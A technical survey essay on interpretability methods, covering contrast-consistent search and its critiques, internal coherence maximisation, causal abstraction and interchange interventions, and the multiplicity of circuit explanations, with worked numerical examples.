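For most concepts, nobody can list in advance the relations that a feature must satisfy. Truth is an exception, because logic supplies some of them. A statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, whatever their subject. So if a language model has a feature for truth, a researcher might be able to find it by searching the activations for something that follows this rule, without labelling any statement as true.

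Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logical consistency to single out the feature for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find the knowledge in a model even when its outputs are unreliable. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to get high scores from human raters may make errors that the raters miss.

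### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token of each.

The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, the researcher subtracts the mean activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If the "Yes" activations average 5 along some direction and the "No" activations average 1, both groups average 0 after this normalisation.

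A probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

p(x) = σ(θ·a(x) + b)

Here a(x) is the normalised activation vector, θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss pushes one probability in each pair towards 0. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In this example the average is 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

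Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Putting a list of absurd answers before the questions (for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon) cut the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But a list of correct answers had similar effects, so the unusual format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did.

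Burns and colleagues explained the success by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features are likely to share.

### Every yes-or-no property passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot support this explanation. Let v be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = v(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − v(q). Its losses are

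consistency: [v(q) − (1 − (1 − v(q)))]² = [v(q) − v(q)]² = 0

confidence: min{v(q), 1 − v(q)}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either v(q) or 1 − v(q) is 0, so the total loss is the lowest possible, whatever v means. The table gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for three such rules. Alice is an imaginary person who thinks that grass is not green and that Paris is in Italy.

| Question | Correct answer is "Yes" | Alice's answer is "Yes" | Question mentions a number |
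| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is grass green? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Does 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Every pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so all three columns have zero loss. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 such columns, all with zero loss. The 15 wrong ones resemble reasoning shortcuts, since they satisfy every rule the designer wrote down.

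The theorem guarantees that these probes exist, but a linear probe on a model's activations may not be able to express them all. With few questions, it can approximate most of them. If the eight activation vectors are linearly independent before normalisation, a linear probe can get as close as we like to zero loss on 14 of the 16 columns. The exceptions are "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything. After normalisation, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts each average zero along every direction, so no linear probe can put all the "Yes" texts on one side of its threshold and all the "No" texts on the other. Normalisation therefore removes two wrong answers, but the other 13 can get as close to zero loss as the right one. With more questions, the outcome depends on how the model's activations are arranged.

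### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Without these words, CCS classified the reviews well using activations from the language model Chinchilla. With them, its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting points, instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly.

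This is surprising, because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that it can happen when the gap between the "positive" and "negative" texts depends on the extra word. Suppose the gap along some direction is 6 with Banana and 2 with Shed. The average gap is 4, so normalisation leaves a gap of +2 for Banana and −2 for Shed. A probe that reads this direction assigns opposite values to the two texts in every pair, just as a probe for truth would.

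Two methods that ignore logic made the same mistake. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data points into a chosen number of groups. When the team ran them on the differences between the two activations in each pair, both separated Banana from Shed. On ordinary prompts, PCA and CCS also agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Burns and colleagues had already found that PCA did nearly as well as CCS, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. CCS's accuracy seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, which differ in little besides truth, rather than from the consistency rule.

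A more realistic distractor was someone's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained on correct labels still did well, so the information about the reviews remained. The three methods may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, though. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether the two sentiment words in the text match would give the same results.

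A subtler prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla copied her errors about companies and were right about other topics, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this effect in three other models. In Mistral 7B, they found that Alice's explicit opinion reduced most CCS probes to chance accuracy on the reviews, but few probes learned to predict her opinion. How badly a distractor interferes therefore depends on the model.

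### Which answer means "true"?

Even if training finds truth, the loss does not distinguish it from falsehood. Replacing every probability p(x) with 1 − p(x) changes the consistency loss to [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², which equals the original because squaring removes the sign. The original confidence loss can change slightly, but only because it rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2, the corrected total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The replacement turns these probabilities into 0.1 and 0.8, and the total is still 0.02, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

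They proved that this works for any chosen set of questions, so one can flip some answers and leave the others alone without increasing the CCS loss. A linear probe may be unable to flip only some answers, but it can always flip them all by reversing the signs of θ and b, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). No arrangement of the activations could remove this ambiguity, so CCS needs at least one anchor, as the dots at 0, 1 and 2 did.

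Burns and colleagues chose between the two versions by scoring both against the correct labels and reporting the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 20% of the time would count as 80% accurate. They used the labels only for this choice. Someone without labels would need at least one question with a known answer, and preferably several, because with only one, a mistake would reverse every answer.

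They also suggested a way to tell which side of the probe is true without labels. If the probe puts "grass is green" and "Paris is in Italy" on opposite sides, one of them is true and the other is false. The statement "grass is green and Paris is in Italy" must then be false, so whichever side it falls on is the false side. This assumes that the model evaluates such combinations correctly. It also relies on knowing what "and" means, because every rule of logic would still hold if we swapped true with false and "and" with "or". An "and" statement is true only when both parts are true, so after swapping true with false it is false only when both parts are false, which is how "or" works. Researchers already know what "and" means, so this requirement is easy to meet, but that knowledge doesn't come from logical consistency.

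### Removing the distractors

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to Banana and Shed, the gaps of 6 and 2 both become zero. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B.

| Distractor and method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct labels |
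| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. This would hold if truth added opposite amounts to the two activations, because those amounts would cancel in the average. But both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average could show whether the review is positive. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, then in the cluster of positive reviews the "positive" text would always be the true one, and normalising that cluster would remove truth along with the distractor. Laurito and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

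They also say that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. On a set of true and false claims, instructions to answer literally and carefully raised the accuracy of PCA from 66% to 79%, with either kind of normalisation. If the probe measured the model's knowledge, these instructions shouldn't change its accuracy.

### Changing the objective

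Others replaced the loss. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, looked for a direction that minimises

λM − (1 − λ)D

where D is the average squared difference between a pair's two activations along the direction, and M is the average squared sum. The method therefore favours directions that separate the two texts without moving their midpoint. It averaged 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS, but the researchers used correct labels to choose λ, so the gain isn't evidence that the method would do better without labels. Directions chosen at random averaged 64%. They concluded that the contrast pairs, and not the exact form of the loss, are responsible for the success of CCS.

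Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn. On Amazon product reviews, the full method reached 93%, the confidence loss alone reached 94%, and the consistency loss alone, which expresses the logical constraint, reached 67%.

A small example suggests why. Suppose a pair's activations are 0.1 and 0.1 along a quiet direction, where activations vary little, and 3 and −2 along an informative one. The quiet direction gives both texts a probability of about 0.52, for a consistency loss of 0.0025. The informative direction gives 0.95 and 0.12, for a loss of 0.005. The consistency loss is lower for the quiet direction, although that direction doesn't distinguish the two texts. The confidence loss corrects this by favouring directions along which the activations vary a lot, even if the variation has nothing to do with truth, which also helps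 to explain the banana result.

Schouten and Bloem therefore measure the sum of the two activations relative to their size. This ratio is 0.2/0.14 = 1.4 for the quiet direction and 1/3.6 = 0.28 for the informative one, so the better direction now has the smaller ratio. The best directions can be computed exactly, so the result does not depend on a random starting point. Accuracy was similar to CCS. The solution can also be used to detect when a dataset's pairs differ in more than one feature, and CCS was unreliable on such datasets.

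One such feature is polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" differ in both polarity and truth, and Schouten and Bloem replicated an earlier finding that language models encode the two in a shared subspace. A single "truth direction" may therefore be the wrong thing to look for.

### Using the model's own sense of coherence

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) drops the search for a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that a pretrained language model finds mutually predictable. For each example, they show the model all the other examples with their labels and measure how probable it finds the remaining label. The score for a labelled dataset is

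score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of all labels) − (number of logical inconsistencies)

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. A search procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score.

They illustrate this with four statements about harmlessness: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Four statements have 16 possible labellings. Logic requires one statement in each opposing pair to be true and the other false, which leaves four labellings. The labels are predictable from one another under the rule that honest conduct is always more harmless, but also under the rule that dishonest conduct always is. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the honest rule because it has learned from text how people use the word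 "harmless", and this learned association selects between the two rules.

This extra information helps a great deal. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, models that learned from ICM's labels reached 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% with correct labels and 63.0% for CCS. On checking solutions to maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%. Starting the search with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, so the initial labels do not decide which side counts as true. Removing the logical rule made little difference on the misconception questions, but the rule was essential for picking the better of two responses to a user, where the search without it almost always gave every example the same label.

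ICM fails if the model doesn't already associate the task with the intended concept. The team made pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives them. If the first answer has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 1/4 given the first, the joint probability is 1/8 and the pair takes three bits to describe. Choosing coherent answers therefore means choosing answers that the model can describe in few bits. The method needs no new labels because, in their words, the signal is "already embedded in the pretrained prior".

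The paper's main theorem concerns learners that also have some labelled examples, and the extension to purely unlabelled data relies partly on a conjecture. The paper defines accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the answers, so if that process tends to produce a popular falsehood, coherence will favour the falsehood.

### When another concept competes with truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well these approaches work when another concept is more prominent than truth. They included CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model its own labels. They also trained a probe on number comparisons, an easy task with known answers, hoping it would find truth in general. The many known answers anchor the probe, but they help only if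 the easy and hard tasks share a feature for truth.

They first gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution's punctuation was changed, and less than 2 when its tense was changed. The team suggests that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve the results here.

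The team also used political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, except for combinations of many PCA directions. Similar combinations helped in some other tests, as did combining unlabelled training with training on easy labelled examples, but neither helped reliably.

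A feature for truth should also give neutral scores to statements that are neither true nor false. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with value judgements, such as whether the right to bear arms is fundamental, every method without correct labels for the task gave scores that varied about as widely on the value judgements as on the maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no labels to check against.

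### What more logic could add

CCS checks consistency only under negation. Checking "and" and "or" as well would exclude many distractors, such as the property "mentions a number". "Grass is green and 22 + 59 = 237" and "Grass is green or 22 + 59 = 237" both mention a number, but the first is false and the second is true. A truth feature must therefore give them opposite values, which "mentions a number" does not. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect richer methods to avoid distractors such as Banana and Shed.

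However, the rules for "and" and "or" constrain only the labels of combined statements. We can label four unrelated statements true or false in any of 16 ways and then work out a consistent label for every combination, so consistency rules out none of the 16.

Entailment rules out more labellings. Suppose we label four statements as true or false: that a jar holds more than 10 beans, more than 20, more than 30 and more than 40. Each statement entails those with smaller numbers, so only five of the 16 possible labellings are consistent. Each of the five describes a possible jar, so someone has to count the beans to learn which is correct.

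Requiring coherence across thousands of questions would eliminate far more labellings, but one that matched a character's consistent false beliefs would survive. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what such characters think, regardless of what would make a state the model's own belief. Collin Burns argues that there would be few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because separate features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

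Real people contradict themselves, so a strict enough test might rule out many of these features. But a model's own knowledge is also patchy, and its representation of a careful reference book might be more consistent than either. We don't know whether a stricter test would pick out the model's own knowledge over these other features, because Canavan and colleagues did not study consistency rules more sophisticated than those of CCS and the self-labelling method.

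## Does intervening on a feature settle what it means?

Probes, similarity matrices and consistency rules all use activations that a network produced in the ordinary way. A researcher can also change an activation and see how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that refuses some requests. A probe on one layer might predict refusals only because an earlier concept affects both the layer and the refusal by separate routes. If a researcher sets the layer's activations directly and the refusal rate changes, the layer does affect refusal, at least for prompts like those in the test.

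### Swapping a value between two inputs

Take again the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Let B₁ be 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and define B₂ the same way for the second pair. The natural algorithm answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

If we code each object as 0 or 1, a network can do this with four hidden units. This is a simplified version of a network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*:

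h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't. An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁. An interchange intervention tests this by giving the network a value from a different input:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair match and the second don't, so the output is 1, "no".
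2. Run it on a source input, (0, 1, 1, 1), whose first pair don't match. Here h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 1.
3. Run the base input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with 0 and 1. The output is now |1 − 1| = 0, "yes".
4. Make the same change to the algorithm. The base input has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the source has B₁ = 0. Replacing B₁ with 0 makes it equal to B₂, so the answer is "yes".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. Sixteen possible inputs give 256 pairs.

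| Units swapped | Best probe accuracy for B₁ | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 100% |
| h₁ only | 75% | 66% |
| An extra unit that copies B₁ but has no outgoing weights | 100% | 50% |

A probe cannot distinguish the first row from the last. Swapping the extra unit does not change the network's output, so the output matches the algorithm's only when the two inputs already have the same B₁, which is half the time.

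Causal abstraction generalises this test. It uses a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

for every intervention i that the claim covers. In the example, τ sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't locate each variable in the network. For that, the researcher also has to assign separate groups of units to separate variables, as we did with h₁ and h₂.

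Training rarely produces such tidy groups. In networks that had learned the equality task, researchers found no set of units that worked as B₁, but the algorithm fitted after they rotated the activations. Distributed alignment search, described in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), learns such a rotation. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces a few of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Only the rotation is trained, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

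A successful swap is good evidence that a state has a certain role in the computation. To get from that role to a meaning, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. If x₁ and x₂ stand for shapes, B₁ means that the shapes match. If they stand for the directions of two arrows, B₁ means that the directions match, even though the units and swaps are the same.

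### Several circuits in one network

Swaps may also support more than one account of the computation. Consider a network for XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. It has four hidden units:

p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = a + b, s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output is p + q + r − 2s, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| a, b | p + q | r − 2s | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
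| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units p and q alone can produce every answer, by the rule "a without b, or b without a". Units r and s alone can too, by the rule "at least one, but not both". Deleting either pair leaves the behaviour intact, so neither pair is necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, where redundant pathways can compensate when a researcher disables one.

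Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations for networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned XOR. They took every circuit that connected the inputs to the output, ran it as if it were the whole network, and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that its value always followed from those of the gates before it. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

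They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and trying every way of assigning the algorithms' gates to groups of units. Even after they dropped redundant assignments, 159 had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including assignments for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four gates.

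It is unclear how far these results apply to language models, because nobody can list all the circuits in one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having many explanations may be harmless if the aim is to predict or control the output. It matters more if the aim is to know whether a particular unit stands for "both" or "at least one". Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle this in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

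### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search recodes activations by rotating them. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible recoding, which is far more permissive.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a simple example. Suppose a network does the equality task with one unit, D₁, that is 1 if the first pair match, and another, D₂, that computes the final answer in a single step. The output just copies D₂, so it never uses D₁. Now recode the two units as follows:

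- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

After the recoding, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, although no unit had that value. Take a base input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't. Then D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Swap in B₁ = 0 from another input and keep B₂ at 0. Converting back gives D₁ = 0, and D₂ must differ from D₁, so D₂ becomes 1 and the network answers "yes". The natural algorithm gives the same answer, and the two agree on every other swap. The network therefore passes the test for an algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂, even though the comparison happens in the recoding.

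Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen. If a network performs a task, then any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some recoding, which they call an alignment map. The theorem also assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
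- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough for its layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Since each activation vector identifies its input, the map can recode the vector as the value of the algorithm's variable plus a label for everything else. A swap creates a new combination of value and label, and the map can decode that combination into any activation vector that makes the network give the required answer. The theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs produce, but researchers normally use these interventions.

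The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so the team trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the equality task, rotations matched the natural algorithm poorly in the third layer, but nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The nonlinear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copied the first object into its internal variable, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to match this algorithm.

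The next experiment tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model should complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm with Pythia models that had random weights, reaching perfect accuracy at every size tested. They could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. Since the random models had not learned the task either, the algorithm must have come from the map.

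Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks may encode some variables nonlinearly, so a test that allows only linear maps could miss them, but a test that allows every map passes no matter what the network encodes.

### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps, but this restriction assumes that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known example of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, which supports the assumption. But some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay on the same line, so no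 linear subspace could hold one without the other.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model in which a direction N controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a unit G that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights. Suppose N is −1 for "is" and positive for "are", and G is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman".

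A swap along the diagonal between G and N changes both by the same amount until their sum equals the source's. The sum is −3 − 1 = −4 for "the man" and 3 − 1 = 2 for "the woman". Swapping the second sum into the first sentence adds 3 to both G and N, making them 0 and 2. The model now predicts "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

A swap between two sentences about women would expose this example, because the model would still predict "is". But the team also found such parasite features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

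Méloux and colleagues report that defenders of distributed alignment search answered an earlier criticism of this kind by saying that the method's explanations still predict and control the output. That is a good defence of the method as a control tool, but it is not evidence that the model uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A researcher could allow nonlinear maps but ask how complex a map has to be. Sutter and colleagues tested maps of different complexity on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the name task at about step 3,000 of training. Their most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Simpler nonlinear maps became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

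This suggests that training made the variable easier to read, and it is a better reason to believe in the variable than high accuracy alone. But this reasoning assumes that a variable the network uses will be simple to extract. There is also no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never resolved it. Sutter and colleagues say their results make the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even these maps may partly learn the task.

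### Trying new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of people's names. It did well on new sentences that used those names, but its accuracy was low when they tested it on a different set of names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* answers the theorem by appealing to generalisation. It accepts that if the map is unrestricted, a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the map does provide control over the output. But it argues that only some of these implementations explain anything. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether the two items match. The same algorithm predicts that the child will succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state represented sameness only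 within a limited range of objects. Similarly, researchers have used linear maps to find variables in language models that helped predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

This standard assumes that the network handles new inputs with the same mechanism. If it uses one mechanism for shapes and another for arrows, a correct account of the shape mechanism will fail when tested on arrows. The researcher also has to decide which new inputs are fair, and every test leaves some inputs out.

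### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends a similar check for interpretability, applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. A trained network that scores higher than all of 20 random copies has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

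Comparing against random networks takes little compute and is often informative. Nonlinear maps fail this check on the name task because they also score 100% on random networks. Other comparisons answer narrower questions. Randomising one block of layers tests whether a result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained network can show when in training the result appeared.

Using a random network as a baseline assumes that whatever a method finds in it is an artefact. But random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, and a trained network may use that information, so scoring no better than random doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Beating the baseline is also, in the paper's words, "a low bar". The XOR network above does better than chance but still has two explanations. The paper distinguishes this ambiguity from estimation error, which more data can reduce.

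### Accepting a class of interpretations

Another response is to report every explanation that fits, much as a statistician reports a range of plausible values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions q about the network. Its error is

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where E averages over the questions and D measures the size of each mistake. If the questions are all interchange interventions, and each mistake counts as 1, then L(e) is 1 minus the interchange-intervention accuracy. When several explanations share the lowest error, the honest result is the whole set. The set depends on the questions. If some explanation answers everything perfectly, then dropping questions can only leave the set as it was or enlarge it.

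Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, they make variants of each by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variants about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0.

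Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used 100 networks for each program, and networks that shared a program scored high. Pairs of networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. On the name task, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

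The test requires knowing which components are irrelevant, but the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had many perfect circuits, each leaving out different components. It also assumes that networks with the same interpretation have activations related by roughly linear transformations. Even a perfect score would show only that two networks share an interpretation, not what it is.

### Two analysts, one model

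If many explanations fit, the one a researcher reports may depend on choices in the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much. European Union law requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give the same explanation of a system. The study analyzed GPT-2 small on the name task and varied seven kinds of choice, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Every option came from a published implementation.

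Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of the combinations), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28.5%).

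Some of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. The disagreement falls to 27.1% when the statement mentions only the layers and each circuit is compared with others of the same size. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so circuit discovery finds something beyond chance. In the original comparison, the choice of how to measure the effect had the most influence, but using the same measure throughout still left 59.4% disagreement.

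The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common, and the circuits were right and wrong on the same sentences hardly more often than chance predicts, given their overall accuracies. They therefore do not appear to be different ways of performing the same computation. This result comes from one small model and one task, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, it is more worrying than the instability of sparse autoencoder features between training runs, because here the network, the behaviour and the software were all the same.

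### Which interventions does a claim cover?

The parasite feature passed or failed depending on which pairs of sentences the researcher swapped. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore scores an explanation by its average agreement over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. A figure such as "98% faithful" is incomplete without that distribution.

Changing the distribution of inputs can reverse a conclusion. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tested image networks on coloured digits. The networks made no errors on new images of the kind they had trained on, which fitted the explanation that they relied on the digits' shapes. But they had learned to use colour, and when the researchers changed only the digit or only the colour, the networks' answers disagreed with that explanation half the time.

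Joshi and colleagues argue that a causal claim should state the quantity the researcher wants to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For instance, the claim that a layer causes refusal could mean that changing the layer raises the average refusal rate on some set of prompts, or that a specific change to the layer would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, which also requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

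In an annotated set of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Researchers often showed that changing a component affects the output, then wrote that the component "encodes" a concept or is "the" circuit for a behaviour. Such an experiment supports only the narrower claim that a particular change to the component had a particular effect on the inputs tested.

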